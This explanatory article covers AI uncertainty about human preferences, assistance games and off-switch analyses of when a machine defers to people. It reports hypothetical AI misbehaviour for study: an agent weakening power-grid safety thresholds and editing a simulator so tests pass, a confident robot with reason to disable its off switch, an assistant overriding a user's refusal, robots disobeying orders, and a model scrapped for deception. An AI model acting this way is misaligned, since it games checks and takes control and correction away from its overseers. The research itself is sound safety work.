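# Uncertainty About Human Preferences in AI Systems and Its Relation to Moral Uncertainty

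## What does it mean for an AI system to be uncertain about what people want?

An AI system has preference uncertainty when it acts on a person's behalf without knowing exactly what that person wants, and keeps track of how unsure it is. Designers usually choose a goal for an AI system, such as winning at chess or keeping people watching videos for longer, and the system pursues it as given. A system with preference uncertainty instead assigns probabilities to a set of possible goals and updates those probabilities as it learns about the person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of this design and argues that it would make machines easier to control.

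### Preferences as numbers

A person prefers coffee to tea if they would choose coffee over tea. To calculate with preferences, economists and AI researchers turn them into a utility function, a rule that gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. For a person who likes coffee best, then tea, then plain water, the numbers could be 1, 0.4 and 0.

When outcomes are certain, only the order of their utilities matters. Most actions have uncertain results, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a café's coffee machine fails half the time, and the customer then gets water. Ordering coffee has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 of a certain tea. If tea were worth 0.6 to this customer, tea would be the better order. A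 utility of 0.4 for tea therefore means that the customer would be indifferent between a certain tea and a 40% chance of coffee with water otherwise.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces this way of thinking from the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

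### The trouble with writing the goal down

A fixed objective is a goal that the system takes as known and never revises. Russell uses the term "standard model" of AI for building machines this way, where people define the objective and the machine does the rest. It works for chess, where the rules define winning. Elsewhere, the written objective tends to leave things out. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 about getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Sadigh said people answer "collision avoidance" when asked what they want from such a car. They also want to arrive, and they don't want the car to brake so often that it makes them sick.

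Designers can patch any one of these gaps once they notice it, and most have been harmless. The worry is that a system good at exploiting gaps will find ones nobody has noticed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources in which a person cares about many attributes but the machine's objective covers only some of them. The paper gives the exact conditions under which optimising the incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Letting the person update the objective over time can lead to better results.

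Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on how much information a designer must specify to be safe when the objective scores outcomes and the agent knows its environment well. The required information grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. The designer has to identify many because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable, and the agent then needs a fallback. In their example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

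The theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets outcomes within a cluster share a value but still treats the clusters as independent. Human preferences are surely more regular than this, so the true burden may be much smaller than the bound. The result also applies only to objectives that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn human preferences as a possible remedy, but leave open when that would be enough.

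Russell's own remedy consists of three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

"What people do" covers more than ordinary choices, since Russell's *If We Succeed* also counts inaction, requests, permissions and even social structures as evidence. The principles rest on the assumption that no list of goals will be complete, so the machine has to keep learning while it works. Russell still held this view after OpenAI scrapped a planned model in autumn 2026 because tests had shown it to be deceptive. In an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he called machines that know exactly what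 people want an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).

### When uncertainty makes a difference

Uncertainty alone does not make a machine behave differently. Suppose a system has to bring a user a drink, and it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting coffee and 0.3 to tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the system cannot learn more, coffee has an expected utility of 0.7 and tea 0.3, so it serves coffee. A machine with no uncertainty, built with the fixed objective "coffee is worth 0.7 and tea is worth 0.3", would do the same.

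This holds in general. Let the system give probability p_i to each candidate utility function U_i, and let P(o | a) be the chance that action a leads to outcome o. The expected utility of a is then

Σ_i p_i Σ_o P(o | a) U_i(o) = Σ_o P(o | a) Ū(o), where Ū(o) = Σ_i p_i U_i(o).

The right-hand side is the calculation of a machine with no uncertainty about its objective, which is Ū, the average of the candidates. Uncertainty still affects what that average is. If the options also include a hot chocolate that the user would value at 0.8 either way, the system serves it. A machine with Ū fixed in advance would do the same, even though the choice looks like prudence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyses when a machine would let a person switch it off, calls this equivalence well known and notes that it assumes the agent cannot learn any more about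 its reward.

Now let the system ask, at a cost of 0.1 for the delay and the bother, and suppose the user answers truthfully. Whatever the answer, the user gets the right drink:

- serve coffee at once: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
- ask, then serve: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking is the best option, better than serving hot chocolate too. The machine with the averaged objective would never ask, because even after being told "tea", it would still rate coffee at 0.7 and tea at 0.3, serve coffee, and end up with 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The algebra fails at the step that treats P(o | a) as the same under every candidate utility function. Once the system can ask, the drink it serves depends on which utility function is the true one, and averaging the candidates beforehand removes that dependence.

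The answer raises the expected utility from 0.7 to 1, and decision theorists call this gain of 0.3 the value of information. The system should ask whenever asking reduces utility by less than 0.3. If it had assigned a 95% probability to coffee, the answer would have added only 0.05, less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so it should just pour the coffee. The expected-utility calculation determines when to check with the user, so nobody has to programme a separate rule for it.

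*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this comparison to assistants that converse in ordinary language. At each turn, the algorithm updates its probabilities about what the user intends, estimates the net value of asking a clarifying question and of acting, and takes the better option. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead because an exact solution would take too much computation.

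A machine cannot put off all action until it has finished asking people what they want. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of a household robot that had to learn how its owners want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. Such a robot would be useless. It should bake the cake now, and stop to find out more before doing anything that would rule out an option its owners might want.

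### Learning from what people do

A truthful answer removes the uncertainty. Most evidence about preferences is weaker, and the system can use Bayes' rule to work out how much that evidence should change its probabilities. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate utility function by the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

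*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an early formal version of this uncertainty. Its agent has a prior over utility functions and treats the rewards it receives as evidence about the true one. In the simplest case, a reward of 1 in some state rules out every utility function that assigns that state a different value. Human choices can't rule out utility functions with this certainty, because people make mistakes. Russell points out that a machine that took every choice as perfect would watch someone lose at chess and conclude that the player wanted to lose.

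A standard way to allow for slips is the noisy choice model, which assumes that people usually pick the better option and err more often when the difference is small:

P(choose a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b)) / temperature))

Temperature is the amount of noise. If a is better than b by one unit and the temperature is 1, the probability of choosing a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. At a temperature of 0.5 it rises to 88%, and at 5 it falls to 55%. As the temperature approaches zero, the errors disappear. The probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature, so a two-unit gap at temperature 2 also gives 73%. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little.

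In the drinks example, the system could also learn without asking a question, by seeing the user pick tea when both drinks are on offer. At temperature 1, a tea drinker would pick tea 73% of the time and a coffee drinker 27%. The probability that the user wants coffee therefore falls from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.27) / (0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.73), or about 0.46. A second choice of tea lowers it to about 0.24. One unexpected choice leaves the system uncertain, but it becomes fairly confident after a few more like it.

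An AI system can treat even a written objective as evidence about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who builds a robot to cross grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. The paper assumes that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind, but that they can make mistakes, much as people do in the noisy choice model. The robot's training map has no lava, so an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour there. The written objective therefore gives the robot no evidence about whether the designer wants it to avoid lava, and the robot should remain unsure.

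In simulations on a grid, with lava on about 5% of the test map, robots that reasoned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. The caution came from combining uncertainty with a rule that the robot plan for the worst case among the objectives it still considered possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward would instead have meant planning with the average objective. The worst-case rule would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected the robot to make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

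### Facts, preferences and morality

Factual uncertainty means not knowing how the world is or what an action will lead to, for example whether there is any coffee left. Preference uncertainty means not knowing which utility function describes a person, for example whether this user wants coffee or tea. Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory or principle is correct, for example whether it is wrong to serve coffee that forced labourers picked, however much the user would enjoy it. Moral uncertainty can persist even when the system knows all the other facts.

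Russell recalls that AI researchers began to address uncertainty about facts in the 1980s but still treated the objective as known, even in tasks such as recommending medical treatments, where patients, families and insurers want different things. His own proposal concerns preferences, by which he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He avoids the word "values" because it suggests morality, as he explains in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*. He is not trying to equip machines to resolve moral dilemmas, a problem for which philosophers have developed separate theories of choice. But the two problems are not entirely separate, because making the realisation of human preferences a machine's only objective is already a moral decision.

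## Why would uncertainty lead a system to ask first and accept being switched off?

The drinks assistant gained by asking because the answer could change which drink it served. Its user only had to answer truthfully. People who work with a machine also decide what to show it, what to let it do and when to stop it. Researchers study how both sides would behave by treating the situation as a game in which human and machine pursue the same goal, but only the human knows what it is.

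### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The players are a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any AI system. The definition has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
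- a parameter θ, which stands for the human's preferences
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that goes to both players
- a prior over θ and the starting state
- a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.

The game starts with a random draw of θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The robot never observes the size of the reward, so it has to learn about θ from the human's behaviour. The robot doesn't have to share the human's tastes to share the reward. If it notices that someone needs coffee in the morning, it should bring that person coffee, but it shouldn't want any itself.

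An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function by watching them act, assuming they act as well as they can for themselves. But someone making coffee efficiently won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot such things, because its later actions also affect the human's reward.

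Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples.

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot expecting such behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 in the first round but gains them 4.1 in the second.

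The same sacrifice is worthwhile whenever 1 + 50 is more than 92 × (1 − θ), so for any θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is about 0.554. A robot that knows the person reasons this way will infer from "one of each" that θ is somewhere in that range, and making 50 of each is still its best reply. The person teaches and the robot learns because they share a reward, so nobody has to make teaching or learning a separate goal.

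The paper also reports simulations of teaching, in which a human steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. Humans who only maximised their own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. Those who allowed for what the robot would infer also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot estimated the reward better and behaved better after the second kind of demonstration.

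The robot treats asking a question as one more action in the game and weighs its benefits against its drawbacks, as in the drinks example. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which presents a method for solving larger assistance games, lists removing incentives to deceive the human as one of their advantages. In *If We Succeed*, Russell adds that the robot will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value to people it doesn't know.

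These are properties of the best pair of strategies, which is hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can solve the game for both players, and that the robot needs to carry forward only its current probabilities for θ. Even so, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the calculation remains too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. That paper gives an exact solution for games in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty. For repeated play, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that, over time, guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

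Teaching also works only if both players read the signals the same way. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied a robot helping a person choose among options whose payoffs the person was still discovering. When the person used their choices purely as a code, the pair could learn as well as possible. If the robot decoded the choices by a different rule from the person's, the results could be arbitrarily bad.

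### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. If its job is to fetch coffee, it will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch helps it succeed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what changes when the robot tries to maximize the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

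The robot moves first. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or stop it. Let U be the action's utility to the human, where the utility is 0 if the robot is off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would stop it |
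|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, and E for the average over the robot's probabilities. Deferring is worth E[U × π(U)]. A robot that did not defer would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

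Δ = E[U × π(U)] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative.

Deferring beats acting if there is some chance that U is negative, because the human then prevents a loss. It beats switching off if there is some chance that U is positive, because the human then lets a good action through. When U might have either sign, deferring is strictly the best option, and Δ is the smaller of the two gains:

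Δ = min(P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0, P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0)

This holds for any probability distribution over U, but it requires the human's decision to depend on U. Suppose instead that lightning had a 50% chance of cutting the power, regardless of how good the action was. Waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting immediately, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. A robot that expects its action to be useful should therefore protect itself from lightning, but it should not prevent its user from switching it off.

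Uncertainty is one of several proposed ways to make a machine corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists three others. Designers could make the machine indifferent to shutdown, prevent it from learning that shutdown is possible, or make it prefer to be off. A machine that prefers to be off is safe but of little use, because it will switch itself off as soon as it can. An indifferent machine has no reason to keep its off switch working, whereas an uncertain one does as long as the human decides well.

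*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game in which the robot can block or cause a shutdown. A safe machine should do neither, and should work effectively while it is on.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. An AI assistant can book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, but doesn't know how she would feel about it. It treats every utility from −40 to 60 as equally likely, so booking outright has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range. If the assistant proposes the hotel first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, with an average utility of 30. Otherwise she declines and gets 0. Proposing the hotel first therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

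The gain of 8 comes from Alice's veto, which prevents a 40% chance of booking a hotel that would be worth −20 on average. Now suppose the assistant is more confident and its range runs from −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Shifting the range up again gives the last row of the table.

| Range of U | Chance that Alice approves | Book at once | Defer | Incentive to defer |
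|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

When the chance of a bad booking falls from 40% to 10%, the incentive falls to a sixteenth of its size, because the average damage from a bad booking also falls to a quarter. Narrowing the range of possible utilities also shrinks the incentive, even if the expected utility of booking stays at 10. With a range from −10 to 30, the incentive is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 instead of 8.

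The theorem guarantees that deferring is no worse, but the advantage may be tiny. If interrupting Alice made her 1 unit worse off, the assistant should ask her in the first row and book without asking in the other two. A small chance that she declines by mistake could also outweigh the advantage of asking.

Some penalty for asking is useful, though. If the hotel's value to Alice could be anywhere from −60 to 40, booking it is worth −10 on average, so an assistant acting on its own judgement would do nothing. Proposing it is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, the chance that she would like it times its average value if she does. With no penalty for asking, the assistant would propose every idea that had any chance of pleasing Alice, including those it expected her to dislike.

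### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it decides. Neth notes that Hosiasson had proved a similar result in 1931. Let EU(f) be the expected utility of option f now, and EU(f | i) its expected utility after answer i. Then:

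Σ_i P(i) × max_f EU(f | i) ≥ max_f EU(f)

If an agent asked but then chose the option that looks best now whatever the answer, its expected utility would be the same as if it had never asked. If it instead chooses the best option after each answer, its expected utility is at least as high. In the hotel example, "yes" raises the expected utility of booking from 10 to 30, and "no" lowers it to −20, so the assistant books after "yes" and does nothing after "no". The expected utility of asking is again 18.

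The theorem assumes that learning changes neither the available options nor the utilities. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI systems will always meet the last two conditions. Designers may want a system that pays special attention to the worst outcomes, and such a system can turn down free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a capable system should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. However small that possibility is, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility means refusing information. Such situations may be rare, so this objection weakens the guarantee more than the ordinary case for asking.

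Learning from Alice also differs from deferring to her. An assistant that only asks can hear "no" and book the hotel anyway, whereas one that defers lets her decide. If Alice is rational and knows U, both assistants behave the same way, because the one that only asks would follow her answer too. Their behavior differs once her answers can mislead.

The off switch is also the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Under Good's theorem, the robot has a reason to seek information about what people want, but no reason to prefer getting it through the switch.

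### A robot that is certain

Suppose the robot is certain that U has a particular value, u. Deferring is then worth u × π(u). If u is positive, the robot could get u by acting, so it loses by deferring unless the human is certain to allow the action. If u is negative, the robot could get 0 by switching itself off, so it loses by deferring unless the human is certain to stop it. Deferring can match the best alternative if the human is perfectly rational, but can never beat it. Suppose an assistant is certain that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice, but knows there is a 1% chance that she will decline by mistake. Deferring is then worth 39.6, so the assistant would book without asking. If Alice could prevent the booking with an off switch, the assistant would have a reason to disable the switch.

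U depends on facts as well as preferences. An assistant might know exactly how much Alice hates noise but not know that the hotel is next to a building site. If Alice knows about the site, the assistant still gains by deferring to her. The theorem applies to both kinds of ignorance, as long as the human knows U. Uncertainty about preferences matters especially because a capable machine may come to know more than people do about most facts. Wängberg and colleagues describe an agent that is faster and more rational than the human but knows less about the human's utility function.

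Extra uncertainty about human preferences strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful. A robot with many possible actions has to know enough about those preferences to propose a good one. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a noisy estimate of the human's preferences and varied how much it trusted that estimate. The human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. The loss from extra uncertainty was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

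### The written objective as evidence

Some of the robot's evidence comes from the objective its designer wrote. In *Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer's choice with the formula

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true utility the robot achieves in the training environment when it follows the written objective. A larger β means the designer makes fewer mistakes. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer probabilities for the true objective from the written one.

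On the lava-free training map, V does not depend on how the designer feels about lava, so the formula does not change the robot's probabilities about lava. The map does contain grass, so an objective that keeps the robot off the grass is good evidence that the designer dislikes grass. "Inverse Reward Design" also offers a simpler approximation, in which the robot works out how it would behave on the training map and treats that behaviour as demonstrations from the designer. The more it trusts the designer, the more of these simulated demonstrations it uses.

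The same method helped when a sensor reading no longer indicated the same terrain as in training. In one version of the experiment, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training, but on the test map lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its objective literally could head for the lava, because the objective happened to rely on the first sensor. The uncertain robot allowed for the equal possibility that the designer had meant the other sensor, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

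In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements of each square, but it still entered the lava less often than the literal robot. Both did worse when software first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it labeled some lava as the target. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true objective, and it assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic.

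Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, so it does not cover the worst-case rule that these robots followed. A robot using that rule can still recover the value it would otherwise give up by asking the designer, as with the pot of gold. Suppose the robot finds an unfamiliar object that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the designer. If it plans for the worst case, it leaves the object alone and gets 0. Picking the object up without asking also has an expected utility of 0. If the robot asks first and the designer knows the answer, it picks the object up only when the object is worth 10, for an expected utility of 5.

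## Does the system still defer when people make mistakes or know less than it does?

The argument for deferring in the off-switch game assumes that the human knows how good the proposed action is and always decides accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this assumption clearly fails, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the right goal, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond to one, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Most users are more competent than a toddler, but they still make mistakes, and the machine may have information they lack.

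### Noisy humans

For milder failings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy choice model to set π(U), the probability that the human allows an action of utility U. If the robot's probabilities for U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here π′(U) is the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when the action is slightly better. P(overruled) is the chance that the human goes against the robot's best guess.

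The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the off switch worked at random. In the toddler's case, the car is nearly certain that driving on is good, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with U. The first term is therefore close to zero, Δ is negative, and the car drives on. A robot that expects its action to do harm would switch itself off instead of deferring to such a person. If μ is 0, the robot expects neither net good nor net harm from acting, and deferring is best however noisy the human is.

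When people make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary for deferring but not sufficient. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves this for a machine that learns a person's utilities from their choices between pairs of options, when the person struggles to tell similar options apart. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 such machines, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, machines that kept only a single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while those that kept even approximate probabilities sometimes did.

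### How many mistakes are too many?

Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any probability distribution over U, and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. A robot that would otherwise act should defer only if the harm the human prevents outweighs the benefit they block:

P(U < 0) × average loss × P(stop | U < 0) > P(U > 0) × average gain × P(stop | U > 0)

Neth applies the same idea to the assistant that can book Alice a hotel. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the confident case, where the hotel's value to her lies between −10 and 90, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e. Booking at once is worth 40, so deferring is worse when e is above about 1.2%.

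| Range of U | Book at once | Defer | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01e | about 0.01% |

The unsure assistant should ask Alice even if she gets nearly a third of her answers wrong, but the most confident one should stop asking if she errs more than about once in 10,000 answers. However rarely Alice errs, a confident enough assistant will act without asking her.

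Nearly all the damage comes from Alice mistakenly refusing hotels she would like. If her only mistakes were approving hotels she would dislike, deferring could never be worse than booking at once, because the assistant would have booked those hotels anyway.

Whether the assistant should defer also depends on when Alice makes her mistakes. Neth's error rate is the same for a wonderful hotel as for a mediocre one, whereas in the noisy choice model Alice errs mostly when little is at stake. With a range from −10 to 90, the assistant in that model should defer at any temperature up to about 6.6. At that temperature Alice answers wrongly about 8% of the time, far above Neth's threshold of 1.2%, but mostly about hotels that she would barely like or dislike. Deference is therefore more robust than Neth's threshold suggests if people are careful about important decisions, but less robust if they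 are as careless about important decisions as about trivial ones.

According to Neth, a machine might doubt an answer because it may have misheard, or because Alice may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Designers could try to build an assistant that takes every answer as correct, but he thinks such an assistant would understand people too poorly to be useful. For instance, it would do badly at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

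Letting the assistant listen to Alice without having to obey her doesn't help. With an error rate of 2% and a range from −10 to 90, a "no" from Alice has about a 16% chance of being a mistake. Booking after a "no" has an expected utility of about 0.16 × 45 − 0.84 × 5 ≈ 3, so the assistant would book the hotel despite her refusal.

### Refusing to ask

Neth's other argument concerns machines that turn down free information, such as those that give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, such an agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each further improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might weight each improvement by the square of that probability, so a 60% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.36.

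Suppose a hotel has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to Alice and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and Alice answers correctly 70% of the time. If the assistant asks and follows her answer, the result is −10 with probability 0.12, 0 with probability 0.46 and 10 with probability 0.42. The cautious assistant scores its options like this:

- do nothing: 0
- book at once: −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8
- ask, then follow the answer: −10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.42² × 10 = −0.5

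The assistant does nothing, although asking has an expected utility of 3. It would even prefer not to hear Alice's answer, because a "yes" would lead it to book, and it now considers that risk too great. The only harm here is a lost booking. But if acting were the safe choice and doing nothing were the risky one, the same rule would make the assistant act without asking.

Machines can also turn down free information if they work with a range of probabilities instead of a single number, or if they are uncertain whether they will update correctly. More computing power would not entirely remove uncertainty about updating, because any physical system can malfunction and an advanced one would presumably take this into account.

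Designers could respond by not building risk-averse machines. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers it a significant drawback that the machines could not then reflect the caution of the people they serve. Misleading answers are still the harder problem, because designers have some control over a machine's decision rule but very little over how often its users make mistakes.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

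Even a perfectly rational person can make a poor decision if they lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the machine different information and look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff for both.

In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but her assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The user can't tell. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

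| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 the user expects an average of −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects an average of 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user who knows this strategy can tell from the question that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest possible in this game. The assistant therefore serves a perfectly rational user best by acting without asking her half the time.

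If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and it would never need to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer without loss. A machine can also always defer to someone who already knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows.

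Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a second version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on these versions, respectively, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The user agrees only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1.

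If the user can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which she refuses on version 1.0 and accepts otherwise. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the expected payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. She can use her extra knowledge to block only that case because the assistant doesn't ask about type A. If it asked about both types, her refusal on version 1.0 would block type A as well.

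Taking information away from the machine can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer whose skill it doesn't know. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask when there are few or some. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few. When communication is limited, letting the machine send one extra message sometimes makes it defer less too.

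Garber and colleagues assume that asking the human carries no penalty and that the game lasts a single round, and they do not say how often such cases arise in practice. But their examples show that giving the human more information, or the machine less, does not reliably make the machine defer more.

### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what people lose if a robot always obeys them. In their model, the human orders one of several actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to comply. The human follows the noisy choice model, and the robot learns about the human's preferences from the orders. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that picks the best action under its current probabilities does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys. The best robot will always obey only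 if the human never makes mistakes.

Suppose a user values coffee one unit more than tea and orders drinks at temperature 1, and so orders tea by mistake 27% of the time. A robot that has learned this serves coffee whatever the order, and the user gains an average of 0.27 units per drink over having an obedient robot. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Noisier humans eventually gained more from disobedience, but the gains took longer to appear because their orders taught the robot less.

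The result depends heavily on the robot correctly identifying mistakes. Someone who orders tea may just want tea today, but a robot whose model doesn't allow for that will treat the order as a mistake and bring coffee. Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

### A defect or the intended behaviour?

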